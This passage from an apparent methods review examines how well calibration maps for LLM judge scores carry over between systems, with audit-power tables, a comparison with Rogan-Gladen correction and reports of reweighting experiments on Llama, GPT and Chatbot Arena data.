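- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- an "unhelpful" system with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

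| Method | Pairs in the right order | Best system identified | Typical error in level | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Isotonic map | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 | about 95% |
| Isotonic map with length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 | about 95% |

Calibration mostly improved the levels. Adding length improved the ranking further but made the levels slightly less accurate, so which map is better depends on whether the claim is about ranking or levels.

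If every method was right on the four pairs that included the unhelpful system, calibration with length raised accuracy on the other six from about 85% to 91%. If the comparison between the base system and its rerun also came out right half the time, accuracy on the remaining five pairs rose from about 92% to 99%.

The coverage figures exclude the unhelpful system, on which the map failed, so they apply only to systems that satisfy the transport condition. All the included systems were Llama 3 models, and most had the same one-line instruction. A map is more likely to carry over between such similar systems than between models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, whose correct answers Fiedler's judges accepted at very different rates.

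GPT-5 also received the same scoring instructions as the judge. Both rated relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness from 0 to 100. If those instructions led both models to overrate a confident but wrong answer, the residuals would not show it.

The unhelpful system clearly failed the test. Its mean residual was −0.31, meaning that the map overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the map still ranked it last. Landesberg and Narayan give its corrected level as about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others. This seems to be a slip, because the uncorrected estimate would then be 0.79, which would have ranked the system first. More likely, 0.48 is the uncorrected estimate and the true level is about 0.17. Sood's sample of the same data supports this reading. On 20 shared prompts, GPT-5 scored the unhelpful system 0.645 lower than the base system, which averaged 0.754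 across the sample.

The ranking therefore stayed the same because the true gap was very large. If a system only 0.2 worse than the others had been overrated by as much, it would have come first.

Landesberg and Narayan also report a 14-fold saving. With 5,000 prompts and 250 labels from the base system, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly for $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling everything. The $4.05 excludes audits, which Landesberg and Narayan expect to add 10% to 20%. At the same price per label, auditing four systems would add 11% with 50 labels each and 43% with 200 labels each.

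### Checks against tests and people

A smaller experiment used unit tests as the oracle. GPT-4o mini judged programs for 257 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on the base system, GPT-4o with a standard prompt. Two of the four other systems failed the audit. The map overrated GPT-4o mini itself by 0.065 and a system instructed to write buggy code by 0.28. About 31% of the buggy-code system's scores fell below the range that held 90% of the base system's scores, so the map was based on few labels there.

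For the two systems that passed, calibration reduced the typical error from 0.048 to 0.039 with 49 labels and to 0.019 with 244. However, these systems solved 87.2% and 87.4% of the problems, and the base system solved 87.4%. An evaluator who ignored the judge and assumed all three were equally good could have estimated the two systems' accuracy by averaging the base system's labels. By the usual formula, that average has a standard error of about 0.047 with 49 labels and 0.021 with 244. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the labels and the similarity of the systems rather than from the judge.

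*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings that workers gave to AI responses on tasks from occupations they had experience in. On the nine-point scale, a 7 meant that the response was usable without edits. Every configuration ordered responses better than chance, but the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers accepted 61.1% of responses.

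Isotonic calibration brought the average error within 0.003 points of zero for every configuration with nearly complete data. The calibrated scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance must come from differences between workers.

An accurate average does not guarantee an accurate acceptance rate. Suppose workers give half of the responses with a certain judge score a 5 and the other half an 8. The calibration map assigns them all 6.5, so none reaches the acceptance threshold of 7, although workers accept half. When Lyu and Thompson applied the threshold to calibrated scores, the median error in the acceptance rate was 10.7 percentage points. When they instead calibrated the probability of acceptance, the error fell to 0.1 points or less. Evaluators should therefore calibrate the quantity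 they report.

A constant fitted to the labels, without any judge scores, estimated the overall acceptance rate about equally well. Combining judge scores with a limited number of labels also did not consistently give more precise estimates than using the labels alone. Because the judge scores explained so little of the variance, they could reduce the standard error by at most about 4%.

### Numerical calibration against Rogan-Gladen

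Landesberg and Narayan compared their numerical calibration method with Rogan-Gladen on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses, using GPT-4o mini as judge. Both methods used the same number of labels to estimate results for three systems, called "verbose", "terse" and "contrarian", and both had coverage above 95%. Numerical calibration gave intervals of about ±0.015, compared with ±0.136 for Rogan-Gladen at its best threshold. The typical error was 0.004 for numerical calibration and 0.061 for Rogan-Gladen.

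This ninefold advantage is larger than we would expect from the information lost in pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge's average Youden's J was 0.41. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and a system that is right half the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals should be about 1/J, or 2.4, times as wide as the best intervals from the same verdicts. Numerical scores contain more information than verdicts, but probably not enough to explain the rest. The average may include a system on which J was much lower.

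As in Lee and colleagues' simulations, Rogan-Gladen did better than numerical calibration when the labelled responses differed in quality from the responses under evaluation. About 51% of the test cases were positive. Numerical calibration underestimated this rate by 0.14 when 30% of the labelled cases were positive and overestimated it by 0.14 when 70% were. The average bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.007.

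For example, suppose a judge gives a high score to 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. If 30% of system A's responses are good, then 63% of its high-scoring responses are good, as are 10% of its low-scoring ones. If half of system B's responses are good, half of them score high and half score low. Applying A's percentages to B therefore gives an estimate of (63% + 10%)/2, or about 36% good responses, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%.

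This matters for any comparison that reuses a map, because the evaluator is looking for a difference in quality. Here the judge treats both systems identically, but the map pulls B's estimate towards A's level and reduces a 20-point gap to 6 points, although the order is still correct. The same effect may partly explain why the map overrated the unhelpful system but still ranked it last.

Reusing old responses as well as old labels worked much worse. This method scores only the base system's logged responses and gives more weight to those the new system would have been more likely to write. Landesberg and Narayan found that the standard version ordered 38% of pairs correctly and a version with smoothed weights 47%, while guessing would get 50%. One reason was unreliable data on how likely each model was to write a given response. Even for the rerun of the base system, where all the weights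 should have been equal, weighting reduced the effective sample size to 26% of the original. The other reason was that the base system seldom wrote responses typical of the other systems. For the three systems that differed from it, only 19% to 49% of its responses fell in that range. Smoothing kept a few responses from dominating the average but could not supply the missing ones. Afrin and Shihab had a similar problem when they reweighted questions from one task to resemble another, because the wording of the tasks hardly overlapped. Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating new responses whenever possible.

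### How much bias the audit can miss

A system can pass the transport test because its bias is small or because the sample was too small to detect it. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 residuals has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. The test rejects at the 5% level when the observed mean is more than 0.039 from zero. It has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.056, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

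The assumed spread is realistic. In Sood's sample, the labels had a standard deviation of 0.227 and a correlation of 0.39 with the judge's scores, so a straight-line map from scores to labels would leave residuals with a standard deviation of about 0.21.

The table shows the smallest bias that the test detects 80% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.2.

| Labels per system | Standard error | One system tested | Four systems tested, with Bonferroni |
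|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| 800 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

An audit of this size can catch a failure like the unhelpful system's, but it will often miss an error large enough to reverse a close comparison. Suppose B is truly 0.02 worse than A, but A's map overrates B by 0.03, so B appears 0.01 better. With 100 labels, B would still pass the audit about two times in three.

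The test is even weaker with right-or-wrong labels, because their residuals vary more. For a system that is right 81% of the time, like GPT-4o mini on the coding problems, the standard deviation of the residuals can be as high as 0.39. At that level, a test with 100 labels would miss a bias of 0.065 about 60% of the time.

Even a precise audit tests only the average. A map that underrates a system's medical answers by 0.1 and overrates an equal number of its coding answers by 0.1 satisfies the transport condition. In an extreme example from Afrin and Shihab, a judge gives half of the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. If 75% of the low-rated answers and 25% of the high-rated ones are correct, the overall average of 0.5 is right, but every probability is off by 0.5.

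Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing subgroups or ten bands of the score range separately. Dividing 100 labels evenly among ten bands leaves ten in each, which raises the smallest bias that each test can reliably detect to about 0.18. Correcting for running ten tests would raise it further.

An evaluator who has paid for 100 labels from B can, for example, report the interval for the mean residual as well as whether the test passed. A result of 0.01 ± 0.04 passes, but the bias could still be as large as 0.05.

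Another option is to add the mean residual to B's estimate whether or not B passes the test. If the labels are a random sample and the interval accounts for their uncertainty, the corrected estimate of B's average does not depend on transport. Landesberg and Narayan advise against this as the default after a failed test, because it fixes only the mean and leaves the calibration map wrong for individual responses. Those individual errors matter little when the claim is about B's average.

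With the spread in Sood's sample, 100 labels give a margin of about ±0.041 when used to correct the judge's scores and ±0.044 when used without the judge. If a reused map gives a much narrower interval for B, most of the extra precision comes from assuming transport, meaning that r(B) is zero, which 100 labels cannot establish.

Fitting a new map can also be a better use of a small sample than testing an old one. Afrin and Shihab studied maps that evaluators fit on one task and apply to another. They built a test that keeps false alarms below a chosen limit without assuming normally distributed errors, which makes it much more conservative than a t-test. In simulations based on their data, the test detected 2.3% of badly calibrated maps with 512 labels per task and 12.8% with 1,024.

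Calibration maps fitted on 16 labels from the new task were less likely to make the judge's probabilities less accurate than maps reused from an old task. In tests with eight small judges, Platt scaling, a two-parameter method, gave probabilities less accurate than the raw ones in 34% of 448 transfers when the map came from the old task, compared with 12% when it was fitted on the 16 new labels. For temperature scaling, which has one parameter, the figures were 13% and 9%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Platt maps from other tasks made the probabilities worse on average, while maps fitted on 16 new labels did not make them worse in any of 56 transfers.
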